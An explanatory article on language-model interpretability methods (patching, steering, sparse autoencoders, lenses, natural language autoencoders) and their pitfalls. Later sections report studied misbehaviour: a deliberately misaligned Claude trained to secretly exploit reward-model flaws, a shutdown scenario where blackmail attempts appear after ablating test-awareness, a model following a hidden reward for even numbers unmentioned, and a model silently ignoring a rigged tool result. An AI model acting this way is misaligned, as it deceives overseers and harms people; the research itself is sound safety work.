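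An ablation result can be hard to interpret because an activation contains many pieces of information at once. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The model's activations may reflect that the text is in English, that it states a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablation can remove all of this information together.

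Activation patching is more selective. To find where a model represents the landmark, researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replace one activation with the saved one, and measure how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. They repeat this for each layer or component. The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so patching a component has no effect if its activation is the same for both. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead locate information about the language.

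*Steering* needs no second run. Researchers add a vector to the activation, often the average difference between activations with and without some concept:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\mu_{\text{with}} - \mu_{\text{without}})$$

Here $\mu_{\text{with}}$ and $\mu_{\text{without}}$ are the two averages, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The injected-concept test uses this method, and Anthropic has used a related one to swap one concept for another inside Claude. Steering tests whether a change at this place can change the output in a chosen way.

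### Restoring a state or corrupting it

Patching can go in either direction. Take "The Colosseum is in" as the clean prompt and "The Louvre is in" as the corrupted one, and measure the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". Suppose this gap is 3.0 in the clean run and −1.0 in the corrupted run. Copying one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run raises the gap from −1.0 to 2.0. The patch has restored

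$$\frac{\text{patched}-\text{corrupted}}{\text{clean}-\text{corrupted}}=\frac{2.0-(-1.0)}{3.0-(-1.0)}=75\%$$

of the difference, and the model now prefers Rome. This test, called denoising, asks whether the clean activation is *sufficient* to bring back the answer when the rest of the run starts out corrupted.

The opposite test, noising, copies the corrupted activation into the clean run to check whether the clean activation was *necessary*. Suppose the gap falls only from 3.0 to 2.6. The activation would then be largely sufficient but hardly necessary, which is possible if another part of the model holds the same information.

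Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with logic gates. If a component needs signals from both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If it needs a signal from A or B, restoring either one is enough, but corrupting only one has no effect. Someone who only corrupts or only restores components, one at a time, will therefore miss some that matter.

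Sufficiency also has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head (one of several units in an attention block that move information between positions) copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring that neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean value already includes the head's contribution. But the head is still essential, since corrupting it would prevent the model from producing the answer.

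The logit gap between the right and wrong answers can also be a misleading measure, because it grows whether the right answer's logit rises or the wrong answer's falls. A patch that only damages the model may lower the logit of a confident wrong answer and so look like a partial repair. Researchers can detect this by checking the two logits separately. Dalton's experiments on the carry avoided this problem by counting only the exact answer that a flipped carry would produce.

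Probabilities can also mislead, because a component that adds 2 to the logit difference can look important in one case and trivial in another. If only two answers are possible, raising the difference from −1 to 1 increases the probability of the right answer from 27% to 73%, while raising it from 4 to 6 increases that probability only from 98.2% to 99.8%. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore generally prefer logit differences.

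### States the model never produces

Interventions can create activations that never occur in a normal run. Zero ablation can do this because zero may be far from any value a component usually takes. Copying values from normal runs can do it too. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and the model only produces pairs within a distance of 1 from the origin. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and therefore outside that range.

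*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined three common methods, including steering with an average difference, and found that all of them moved activations away from their natural range. This is often harmless. If the later layers ignore the unusual part of the activation, it doesn't affect the rest of the computation.

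Grant and colleagues also built a small network in which an activation that does not occur naturally gives a misleading result. Three units feed a score, and a positive score means that the input belongs to class A. Each class has two natural activations. Both class A activations give a positive score, both class B activations give zero, and the third unit is inactive for all four. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the B activations produces a score of 0.5, so the steering seems to have worked. But the entire 0.5 comes from the third unit, which the network does not use to recognise real class A inputs. When the researchers moved the altered activation to the nearest blend of the two natural A activations, the third unit became inactive and the score returned to zero.

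The damage may also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the same altered activation leads to class A in some contexts and to an unrelated class C in others, including contexts that would never produce C by themselves. Researchers can look for such problems by measuring how far the altered activations are from natural ones and by repeating the intervention in many contexts. But they can't try every context, and a small distance makes hidden effects less likely without ruling them out.

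### Backup components

A model may also compensate for an ablation. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, completes text such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". They found heads that copy the right name, Mary, to the end of the sentence. After they ablated one of these heads, other heads that normally contributed little began to copy the name.

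*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar compensation when models recall facts. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, later components made up for about 70% of what the ablation removed. If a head normally adds 2.0 to the logit gap, for example, ablating it would lower the gap by only 0.6. A researcher who ranked components by this drop would badly underestimate the head's contribution.

Such compensation also occurs outside tasks that researchers design. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes experiments on Pythia-1B, a small open model, using a million tokens of ordinary training text. For each attention head, the researchers looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct contribution to the output was largest. The model compensated for many of the heads in its later layers, but only partly, so ablating them still had a small, noticeable effect.

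Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so researchers can estimate how much an attention head contributes directly to the logits in a normal run. If ablating the head changes the logits by much less than that, other components have probably compensated for its loss. Researchers can then ablate the suspected backups along with the head, or hold later components at their values from the normal run.

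### When the replacement value decides the result

Two ablations of the same neurons can give opposite results. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. He selected 12 MLP neurons whose removal seemed to matter most and measured the logit gap between the right and wrong options.

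Setting the 12 neurons to zero reduced the gap by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the chosen neurons also reduced the gap by 24% on ten new questions, and their individual effects added up almost exactly to the effect of the group. This would usually count as good evidence that these neurons help the model recall capitals.

But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with those from other capital questions, or with their average values, the gap barely changed, because these neurons hardly vary from question to question. Their typical deviation from the average was 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. Zeroing them removed a large, nearly constant signal, while the other replacements left their values almost the same.

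Both results are correct. The model's confidence depends on these neurons being active, but there is no evidence that they carry information about any particular capital. Every replacement came from a question of the same kind, so the neurons could still carry something that all the questions share, such as the two-option format. Taking replacements from a different kind of prompt would test this.

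Comparing the chosen neurons with random ones did not reveal the problem, because most random neurons don't supply a strong constant signal. Amnesic probing is open to the same objection. It sets the activation to zero along the chosen directions, so some of the damage could come from removing a constant that later steps rely on. Replacing the activation along those directions with its average, or with its value for another word, would separate this effect from the effect of losing the information.

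### The dispute over dormant pathways

Patching a whole component can be too crude if it holds several pieces of information, so researchers also patch single directions. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, patching from run A into run B gives

$$h_B' = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v$$

and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Researchers often find $v$ by training: they search for the direction whose replacement best produces the intended answer.

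Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that such a search can find a direction that the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input. It computes three hidden values from the number $x$, which are $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third. The first value varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the input to the output.

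Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines the first two values equally, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is exactly the right output, even though the third value is still 1. The output changed because the difference in the disconnected first value activated the dormant second value.

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in a real model, GPT-2 Small, using the sentences about Mary and John. They searched for a direction that represents which name came first, then patched it between sentences that differed only in name order. A successful patch makes the model assign a higher probability to John than to Mary. They searched in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and in the residual stream after it.

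| What they patched | Reduction in the logit gap | Answer changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

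A reduction above 100% means that the model scores the wrong name higher than the right one on average. In the MLP layer, most of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the next matrix's output, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. No part of the residual stream is completely disconnected from the model's output, so there they removed the part that doesn't directly affect the three main name-copying heads. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. They also found an effective direction in the MLP layer after replacing its weights with random numbers, when the layer could not have learned anything about names.

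In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". They argued that natural activations usually vary partly in ways that later layers ignore, so even a sound direction can have a disconnected part. They applied the check to the third value in the copying network, which carries the signal by design. Patching that value from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 gives an output of 5. They calculated that removing the disconnected part would reduce the output to 1.8, so the check would reject the one direction that is clearly right.

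That figure depends on whether the direction is rescaled, because removing part of a direction makes it shorter. Makelov and colleagues' procedure scales it back to length 1, but Wu and colleagues did not. With rescaling, the sound direction gives 5 again, but the suspect one also gives 5. Without rescaling, the suspect direction keeps 40% of its effect and the sound one only 20%. Either way, the check can't identify the suspect direction in this network. It can be more informative in GPT-2, where the layer's output has 768 dimensions instead of one.

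Wu and colleagues also objected that the MLP direction changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A large percentage reduction in the gap can reflect a tiny change. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the gap shrinks by about half. But GPT-2's average gap on these sentences was about 3.5 logits, so a 46.7% reduction was substantial. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one of them can matter without changing the answer by itself.

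The objection is stronger for a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may only insert the other answer. The experiment on names did not have this flaw, because its test sentences used different names, objects and places from the training sentences. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also joined Makelov and colleagues for the conference version of their paper. In that version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) report that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

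Makelov and colleagues show that a patch can produce the predicted output through a direction that doesn't normally carry the information. Wu and colleagues show that a large disconnected part doesn't prove that this has happened. The MLP layer may really contain two signals about the names that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely, partly because the same argument would apply to almost every MLP layer between two components that communicate.

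The two groups agree that the useful signal is in the residual stream. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching changed the answer as intended about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because everything earlier layers contribute at a position has to pass through it. They also recommend checking which components write to the direction and which read from it. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

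### Why steering is weaker evidence

Steering can also change a model's output through an activation that the model doesn't normally use to produce that output. Suppose someone adds a line to the program that looks up sums in a table, so that it prints the value of a variable called "override" instead of the sum whenever that value is above zero. In normal use, the variable is always zero. Setting it to 73 makes the program print 73 for 47 + 36, and setting it to 12 makes it print 12. Setting the variable controls the output, even though the variable plays no part in producing the usual answer, 83.

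Successful steering shows that the altered activation can affect the output through some route. The model may use this route all the time, or the route may normally go unused, like the override. It is harder to tell which when the steering is strong, because a vector large enough to change the answer may create an activation that the model never produces on its own. According to Grant and colleagues, some experiments multiply the values of features (directions taken to stand for single concepts) by as much as 15.

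To show that the model normally uses the information, researchers need evidence from its own activations. They can check whether the activation already varies along the steering direction when the concept varies in ordinary text. They can then replace the activation's value along that direction with one from a run in which the concept differs, and see whether the output changes as predicted. In the program, every normal run has the same override value, so this replacement would not change the output. A positive result shows only that the model uses the information on prompts like those tested.

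People who only want to control a model may not need this further evidence. If adding a vector reliably makes a chatbot more polite without side effects, the vector is useful even if the model's usual politeness has a different cause. But without that evidence, they shouldn't rely on the vector's direction to monitor the model, because the model could become rude without its activations changing along that direction.

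## Translating internal states into words

A probe can detect only what a researcher has thought to look for. Researchers who don't suspect that a model has noticed it is being tested, for example, won't train a probe to check. Sparse autoencoders, lenses and natural language autoencoders don't require researchers to choose a target in advance. Each takes an activation and produces words meant to describe it, so it can reveal things nobody was looking for. But the words can be wrong, or describe something the model doesn't use.

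### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features out of a large learned set. Each feature $i$ has a direction $d_i$ of length 1. Given an activation $h$, the network decides how active each feature is, which gives a number $f_i$ that is zero or more, and adds up the directions in those amounts:

$$\hat h = b + \sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

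Here $b$ is a constant and $\hat h$ is the rebuilt activation. In the standard version, training minimises the average over many activations of

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation, and the second is a penalty for using features, weighted by $\lambda$. Suppose that activating one more feature at a strength of 2 would cut the squared error by 0.5. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the feature adds 0.2 to the penalty, so activating it lowers the total, but if $\lambda$ is 0.3, it adds 0.6 and the feature stays off.

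The objective used to find features doesn't refer to meaning, so researchers have to label the features afterwards. They collect the passages on which a feature is most active, and a person or a language model looks for what the passages have in common. If the passages are about the Louvre, the Prado and the Uffizi, the label might be "art museums". To test the label, researchers can give it to another language model and ask which new passages will activate the feature.

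In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this procedure on untrained transformers, whose weights were random numbers. The autoencoders still found features that looked interpretable, and an automated test of the labels gave similar scores for untrained and trained models.

One likely reason is that a random network still responds to its input. It produces similar activations each time it processes the word "Paris" and different ones for "carburettor", so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on "Paris". The passages that activate this feature will have something obvious in common because they all contain that word.

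A feature with a sensible label is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the corresponding concept, even if the label scores well, though the control doesn't show that features from trained models are meaningless. Better evidence would be a feature that responds to the same idea in different words and languages when no feature of the random model does, or an intervention on the feature that changes the model's answer as predicted.

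### Three lenses

A lens translates an activation directly into the model's own vocabulary. The oldest of the three, the logit lens, skips all the remaining layers. It takes the residual stream $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's activation into token probabilities:

$$\text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\bigr)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the logits and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling. The highest-scoring tokens are the reading. This works fairly well in late layers, because the remaining layers add little to the stream. Earlier layers may encode the same concept along different directions, and the readings there are often meaningless fragments.

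The tuned lens corrects for this by learning a separate translation for each layer, trained to predict the model's final output. But this training can hide the intermediate steps that a researcher wants to see. If a question requires the model to identify Mars before answering "red", the tuned lens may learn to predict "red" from early signs of what sort of answer is coming, without ever showing "Mars".

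Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which measures effects instead of learning to predict. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here, each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final layer changes when one number in an earlier activation changes slightly. The researchers computed these tables for Anthropic's Claude models and averaged them:

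$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr)$$

The average covers 1,000 passages of ordinary text, every position $t$ in them, and every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards, so it includes effects on later words as well as the next one. If $J_\ell$ left every activation unchanged, the result would be the logit lens.

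Averaging is meant to separate a concept from its use in one context. A slight push towards "spider" might favour "eight" in a question about legs and "web" in a story about an attic. If the push also favours the word "spider" across many contexts, averaging keeps that effect and mostly removes the others. The lens assigns each token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer, which the researchers call a J-lens vector.

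Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains the advantage over the tuned lens in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. A trained predictor picks up whatever tends to follow from thinking about basketball, including results that later layers have not yet computed. A very small change to the activation is too weak to trigger that processing, so its effects stay closer to what the activation already contains.

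When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed a question about the colour of Mars, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network. The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red", but only fragments before the 58% point.

Gurnee and colleagues then compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. The Jacobian lens ranked those concepts higher than the other two lenses did in all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was small in two. It was also the worst of the three at predicting the next token, so a lens can evidently reveal intermediate steps well without being good at predicting the answer.

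A lens reading alone shows only that the activation has a component along directions that usually make certain words more likely. The researchers had to change that component to find out whether the model uses it.

### Swapping a concept the lens can read

The basic experiment swaps two concepts. When asked to think of a sport and name it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Soccer", which the lens had shown just before the answer. The researchers measured how much of the activation lay along the vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby". When they swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged, the model named rugby instead.

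This result is partly built into the method, because the lens is designed to find directions that make the model output particular words. The researchers therefore asked whether other representations of the same concept would work equally well. To get a vector for each concept without the lens, they recorded the activation after "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into the closest match that a combination of 16 J-lens vectors could produce and the remainder.

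The limit of 16 is needed because there are more tokens than numbers in an activation, so an unlimited combination of J-lens vectors could reproduce almost any activation. With the limit, the lens-readable part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of a concept vector's variance. The researchers repeated the swap with each part and counted how often the new concept reached the model's top five outputs.

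| What the researchers swapped | New concept in the top five outputs |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% |
| Lens-readable part of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |
| Remainder, with the lens-readable part held fixed | 0% |

The last row is a control for indirect effects. Changing the remainder might cause later layers to compute the new concept and write it into the lens-readable part, which would then produce the answer. To prevent this, the researchers clamped the relevant J-lens values, holding them at their values from the normal run at every layer and position. The remaining 5% disappeared, so it was apparently due to this indirect effect.

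The researchers scaled every change to the same size, which limits what the comparison between 59% and 5% can show. A part with 6–7% of the variance has only about a quarter of the vector's length, so equalising the sizes strengthens it relative to the remainder. The experiment shows that lens-readable directions are far more effective for a change of a given size, but not that they contribute twelve times as much in a normal run. The clamping control doesn't depend on that comparison, and it also suggests that the effect runs through the lens-readable directions.

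A version of the injected-concept test gave similar results. The model reported a concept about as often when the researchers injected only the concept's lens-readable part as when they injected the J-lens vector. It seldom reported the concept when they injected only the remainder, even when that injection was several times stronger.

### Steps the model doesn't write down

Less obviously, a lens built to find words the model could say can also find unstated steps in its reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider and then recall how many legs spiders have. The lens showed "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside the model changed the answer from 8 to 6.

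Across 50 questions of this kind, swapping the intermediate concept made the matching answer the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers. This suggests that the concept swap does not work by replacing the answer directly, as it could if the vector for "spider" already contained a little of "8". In that case, both swaps should work at the same layers.

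The researchers also repeated the test with vectors they found without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. On 90 questions, swapping only the lens-readable part of these vectors redirected the answer 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time, much more often than in the naming task. When they clamped the lens-readable part, this fell to 6%, so most, but not all, of the remainder's influence on these answers also passed through directions the lens could read.

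Two other cases involve planning and arithmetic. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight", the rhyme the model was preparing, before the second line began. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also affected the word before it. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top-ranked number in the lens was 21, then 42, and finally 49. In patching experiments, each number depended on the same layers where the lens had shown it, so the order is less likely to be an artefact of the lens.

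A concept that the model can use in one calculation may also be available to others. For example, the researchers swapped France for China in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to match. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the standard swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and a double-strength swap succeeded in 101. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had barely detected in the normal run. Swaps of number words succeeded least often. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or represent them along directions that don't match the vectors for single number tokens.

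### What guides the next word without being named

The same experiments show that a lens can mislead anyone who treats it as a complete account of what the model is using. In one prompt, a passage led up to an adjective. When asked for the next word, Sonnet 4.5 chose the adjective "unacceptable", but no word for "adjective" appeared in the lens readings. When the researchers instead asked which part of speech came next, such words appeared at three positions in the same passage. Both answers fit the grammar, even though the label appeared only when the question required it.

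A test with line lengths also included an intervention. The model received text broken into lines of similar length and either continued it or answered a question about the length. When it continued the text, it broke the line in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. Swapping the J-lens vector for each number in the forties with the vector for the matching number in the sixties did not change the line break. When the prompt asked for the length, the model's answer was 46, the lens showed numbers at twenty positions, and the same swap changed the answer to 65. When the prompt asked only for the first letter of the number, the answer was F normally and S after the swap. The pattern was similar across 11 passages.

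A word can also appear in the lens without affecting the task. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal state. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted it. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about as often in all these tasks.

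So a missing word is poor evidence that the model lacks the information, and a word that appears may be irrelevant to what the model is doing. The difference seems to depend on whether the model must report the information or apply it in a way that the prompt specifies. Gurnee and colleagues use "automatic" for processing that requires neither, but they can't yet predict which kind of processing a new task will need.

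The researchers found a broader version of this result when they removed the lens-readable content altogether. At each position, they removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. The strongest form of this ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer at once, which fits the idea that the model uses its written reasoning as scratch paper.

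### Is it a workspace?

Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens-readable part as a global workspace, a term from neuroscience. In global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared space that all of them can read. The researchers claim that Claude is functionally similar because a small set of its representations is available for report and for many kinds of reasoning. They take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

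Dehaene and Naccache, two of the scientists who developed the theory, largely accept the comparison. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they call the work a landmark in consciousness research but also list differences. A human workspace sustains its contents through loops between brain areas, whereas information in a transformer passes through the layers once for each token. The lens finds about 25 active vectors at a time, compared with the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory, although many of the 25 overlap in meaning.

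Their suggestions led to further experiments. In one, the model read a passage that implied France without naming it, and was told either to name the implied country or to name a different one. Removing "France" from the early layers of the supposed workspace didn't stop the model from naming France when asked to, but made it about five times as likely to name France when asked for a different country. The early representation seems to help the model hold back an answer, which a test of naming alone would have missed.

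Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, in *External commentary*, think the experiments give strong evidence for a privileged set of representations but less for a single workspace. Some representations might be available for arithmetic and others for writing stories, through largely separate mechanisms. All the vectors would still look alike in their influence on future words, because the lens selects them for it.

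Nanda asks whether the model has a working memory for intermediate results, leaving aside the comparison with the brain. He is convinced that it does, partly because he can't otherwise explain the rhyme and arithmetic results. He is less sure about the finer details. He also tried to reproduce the findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B.

He reports that the core claims held up, but the individual tests gave mixed results. The tests with translation and misspelled words worked. Swapping a word that the model was about to report had a weak effect in the right direction. The tests with poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the set-up or because the model was less capable.

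The result for two-step questions matters most for claims about reasoning. On Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy. If the vector for Paris is roughly the vector for France plus a direction for capital cities, swapping France for another country also changes the answer directly, even if the model didn't take two steps. The difference in timing is evidence against this explanation for Claude. For Qwen, the swaps don't yet show that the model uses the intermediate concept to reach the answer.

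### Natural language autoencoders

All three lenses return only a list of single tokens. "Prompt injection" (an attempt to smuggle instructions into text that a model reads) appears as two separate words, and the list "spider, legs, eight" doesn't show how the three are related. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe activations in ordinary prose instead.

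Their method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one of the tokens in its prompt and writes a description of up to a few hundred words. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. If $z$ is the description and $R(z)$ the reconstructed activation, the two are trained to minimise

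$$\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement and receives a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. A sparse autoencoder similarly rebuilds an activation, but from a list of features rather than a text.

The usual measure of success is the share of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the models' error to the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the two models together give an error of 3, the share is 0.7. Both models were first trained on summaries of the text that led up to each activation, which alone gave a share of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 in the finished systems.

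The two models could develop a private code, so a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. In some early runs without the practice on summaries, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore tested whether the finished systems depended on exact wording by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French. These changes only slightly reduced the share of variance explained, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning.

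The descriptions contain many false statements about the text the model was reading. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of royal annals that the passage never named. The error rate stayed roughly constant during training. Statements about the general theme were right more often than names and quotations, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Removing true statements damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether a particular statement was true.

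Anyone can make these checks by comparing a description with the passage, but no one can check a claim about what the model suspects or intends this way. A true statement may also come from somewhere other than the activation, because both halves of the system start as copies of the model under study and so already contain the information it learned in training.

An experiment on a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5 illustrates this. Its developers had trained it on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and had taught it to exploit those flaws secretly. Descriptions of its activations sometimes named the invented study, although the researchers had not used those documents to train the verbalizer. That is useful to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned. It is weaker evidence that the particular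 activation contained the study's name, because the verbalizer could have supplied it from its own weights. (A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text found features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting reward models.)

A verbalizer is an entire language model, so like a powerful probe, it may make its own inferences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that it has less room for guesswork than a model that can reread the conversation, because it receives one activation at a time.

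### Editing a description

The reconstructor also lets researchers test a description by editing it. When given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude Opus 4.6 usually finished the couplet with "rabbit". Descriptions of the activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. In one of these descriptions, the researchers replaced the rabbit, carrots and habit with a mouse, cheese and a house. They passed both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted the original result from the edited one, scaled up the difference and added it to the model's activation at that point.

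This worked about half the time. At a high enough strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but some lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The experiment shows that an edited description can be converted into a vector that affects the rhyme. But the edited description included the words it was meant to produce, so the vector may have just made those words more likely, regardless of what the model had planned.

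In a second experiment, the prompt asked for an odd number but included a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised. Applying the resulting change at a single token made odd answers more common than a random change did. The edit didn't name any number to output, so promoting the edited words doesn't explain the effect as easily. The result still has the usual limits of steering.

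### Measuring an unspoken belief

Developers test models in staged situations and need to know whether the models detect the staging. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It did not blackmail him or mention a test in its written reasoning, but descriptions of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

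Nobody can check that reading against what the model really believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their measurement rose and fell when the belief should. For each conversation, they took 50 random tokens from the model's responses, generated a description of the model's internal state at each one, and had a language model judge whether the description referred to being tested. They counted the model as aware of being tested if at least one description did. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

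The researchers predicted that the measurement would be higher on tests than in ordinary use, would change when they steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested, and would fall when they rewrote the tests to look more realistic.

The method marked the model as aware of being tested in 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, and both were about designing tests. It did so more than 5% of the time on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Steering changed the measurement in the predicted direction on all six evaluations tried. More realistic wording lowered the measurement or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations, though several differences were small enough to be chance.

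Each result has another possible explanation. Tests contain test-like wording, and a system that reacted only to such wording would give higher readings on tests and lower ones after a realistic rewrite. Steering doesn't change the prompt's wording, but the researchers made the steering vectors from a prompt saying that the model was being tested, so adding them could put the topic of testing into the activations without making the model believe it is being tested. Together, the three results are good evidence that the method detects a representation of being tested, but weaker evidence that this representation amounts to a belief about the current conversation.

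The share of conversations marked also means little by itself. If each description had a one in a thousand chance of being a false alarm, checking 50 per conversation would wrongly mark about 5% of conversations. The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it marked fewer conversations than the number in which the model openly said it was being tested, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. Even descriptions taken right next to such statements did not mention testing. The measurement is therefore better for comparing evaluations than for estimating how strongly a model suspects a test.

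An experiment with the Jacobian lens tested whether such a representation affects behaviour. In versions of the blackmail test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" from Sonnet 4.5. The share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13. Nanda points out that the removal may only have stopped the model from writing those words, so that its later reasoning lacked a statement that usually steers it away from blackmail. He still expects the representation itself to have some effect, but this experiment can't separate that from the effect of the missing statement.

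### Checking a reading with another method

A description is most useful when it suggests something researchers can check in another way. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language, and the descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model began its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples in the data.

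In another case, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The answer alone doesn't show whether the model ignored the tool, recalculated after seeing the result, or relied on an answer it already had.

The descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 before using the tool and returned to that answer afterwards. To check this, the researchers used attribution graphs, which estimate how features from a sparse autoencoder contribute to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model processed the original problem. Both this feature and one for the tool's 92 contributed to the final answer, but the 91 feature had more influence.

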